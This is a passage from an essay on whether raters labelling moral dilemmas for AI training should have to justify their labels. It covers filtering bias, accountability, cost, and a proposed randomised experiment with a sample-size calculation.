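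The same reviewer would also reject people who do have an opinion. Someone labelling in a second language might write only "bad to lie". A retired nurse might be certain, after thirty such nights, that the lie was right, but unable to say why. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent raters does not obviously remove one kind of person. Filtering out raters who write poorly would, because writing ability depends partly on schooling and first language.

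This could reverse a verdict even if no one changed their mind. Suppose 60 raters write fluently and 40 don't. Of the fluent writers, 36 find the nurse's lie acceptable and 24 find it wrong. Of the others, 10 find it acceptable and 30 find it wrong, so the full group judges the lie wrong by 54 to 46. If reviewers reject half of the less fluent writers on each side, the remaining raters judge it acceptable by 41 to 39.

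Repeating a few items after a week would be a fairer filter, though it would still penalise people who changed their minds for good reasons. Asking raters to justify a changed label could separate someone who had thought of the pain relief from someone who can't remember the question.

### Should a project require them?

The best argument for requiring reasons is that they reveal which raters were answering a different question from the one they were asked. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a rater who takes "acceptable" to mean "permitted by the hospital" may give the same label every week and pass any consistency check.

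But a project can discover that its wording is ambiguous by asking a small sample of raters for reasons. If 10% of raters misunderstand "acceptable" and each would reveal it in a rationale, the chance that 30 randomly chosen rationales include at least one such case is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The project can then rewrite the question before it collects the other labels. Requiring reasons from everyone has an advantage only for misreadings peculiar to one rater or one item, which a small sample would miss.

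Defenders can also argue that raters owe reasons to the people their labels affect. If a hospital chatbot learns when to comfort and when to inform from labels on items like the nurse's, a family who objects to the result might reasonably ask why the raters chose those labels. Judges publish opinions partly for this reason, but voters cast secret ballots and don't have to explain them, since that would expose them to pressure. Raters are more like judges if a project hires a few people for their judgment and lets their verdicts settle how the chatbot behaves. But if the project wants to know what the public thinks about lying to families, they are more like voters, and requiring justifications interferes with measuring public opinion.

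The main argument against requiring justifications is that raters may give the label they can defend instead of the one they believe. Raters with firm intuitions they can't explain must invent a reason, change their label or leave. One reply is that a moral view nobody can defend may deserve less weight, since prejudice is often hard to explain too. That is sometimes true, but the requirement doesn't separate prejudice from sound intuition, because an articulate bigot can meet it and the retired nurse can't. If the aim is to remove prejudice, varying the nurse's nationality would detect it more directly.

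Another objection is that written reasons cost more. Suppose a label takes 15 seconds alone and 60 with a written reason. For the price of five raters who explain themselves, a project could have 20 who don't. If raters are evenly divided about the nurse, the standard error of the share who accept the lie is √(0.25/5) = 0.22 with five raters and √(0.25/20) = 0.11 with 20, so the larger group gives a much better estimate of how divided people are. However, written reasons sometimes correct a mistake that most raters share, which adding more raters will not do.

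Some people also hope that writing a justification will make raters think harder. Workers labeled web pages more accurately when they had to copy a supporting passage, but the nurse item contains little evidence to search for. The two sets of experiments on moral judgment suggest different conclusions, and neither tested whether people would give the same answer later or still endorse it after hearing the other side.

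### The experiment that is missing

No study seems to have combined random assignment, moral labels and the conditions that psychologists who study accountability consider most important. Such an experiment would randomly assign raters to give no reasons, write reasons that nobody will read, or write reasons for a named reader. Raters in the second group should delete their reasons before submitting their labels, because a promise of privacy may not convince them.

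Within each kind, half of the raters would know the project's view and half would not. Half of those who know a view could read in the guidelines that the research team considers lying to families wrong, and the other half should read that the team considers such lies acceptable. Raters who don't know the view could read, truthfully, that the team's members disagree. If labels move toward whichever view the guidelines state, raters are probably conforming. Movement in the same direction under both versions would suggest that writing itself favours one verdict.

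Raters who write justifications would do so either before or after choosing a label, on separate pages so that they can't go back. Raters who don't write justifications would form two groups, one for each version of the guidelines. The two kinds of rater who do write would form four groups each, because they would also be split by whether they write before or after labeling. That makes ten groups in all.

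All raters should spend at least a minute on each item, since a compulsory pause did about as well as writing for Liu's judges. The project should pay raters for the extra time and record how many quit. It should also require reasons for both verdicts. In *Punishment as a scarce resource*, a sentencing experiment, participants learned that the prison was full and that they would have to justify in writing each decision to send another offender there, but not decisions to give probation. This rule made prison more work to choose than probation. Because participants were also told that the prison was full, it is hard to tell whether that information or the rule changed their sentencing decisions.

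The experiment could measure each standard separately:

| Standard | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Slips | Errors on factual questions about the item, and on items with near-unanimous answers |
| Test-retest consistency | Same label a week later, anonymously and without a box |
| Agreement | Kappa within each group |
| Insensitivity to wording | Same label for two versions that differ only in phrasing |
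| Endorsement | Standing by the label after reading strong arguments for both verdicts |
| Conformity | Movement toward the view stated in the guidelines |

The researchers should choose one main comparison in advance, because with ten groups and six measures some differences will look significant by chance. A sensible choice is to compare test-retest consistency between raters who give no reasons and raters who write reasons for a reader before choosing a label. Neither group would know the project's view.

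The study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that about 14% of labels will be reversed after a week if nobody gives reasons. Suppose the project wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, using the usual 5% significance level. If each rater judged one item, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.14 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,031

Giving each rater 20 items reduces the number of raters needed, but by less than a factor of 20, because a person who wavers on one item will tend to waver on others. If the correlation between a rater's reversals on different items is 0.1, the number is multiplied by (1 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.145, which brings it to 150 raters per group. The 0.1 is only a guess, and if the correlation were 0.3, each group would need about 345.

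Many raters will also fail to return or to pay attention. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and could use the answers of 288, or 62.5%. At that rate, a project would need to recruit 240 raters to keep 150, or 2,400 for all ten groups. A group of 150 would also be large enough to detect effects on norm sensitivity like those Ng and colleagues found, if the items came in the four versions their method needs.

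The study would be too small to show whether the benefit of writing depends on raters knowing the project's view. If writing cut reversals by four percentage points among raters who didn't know the view and not at all among those who did, detecting that difference would take about twice as many raters in each of the four groups being compared. The project could save money by leaving out the groups that write after choosing a label, but then it would not learn whether the order of writing and labeling matters.
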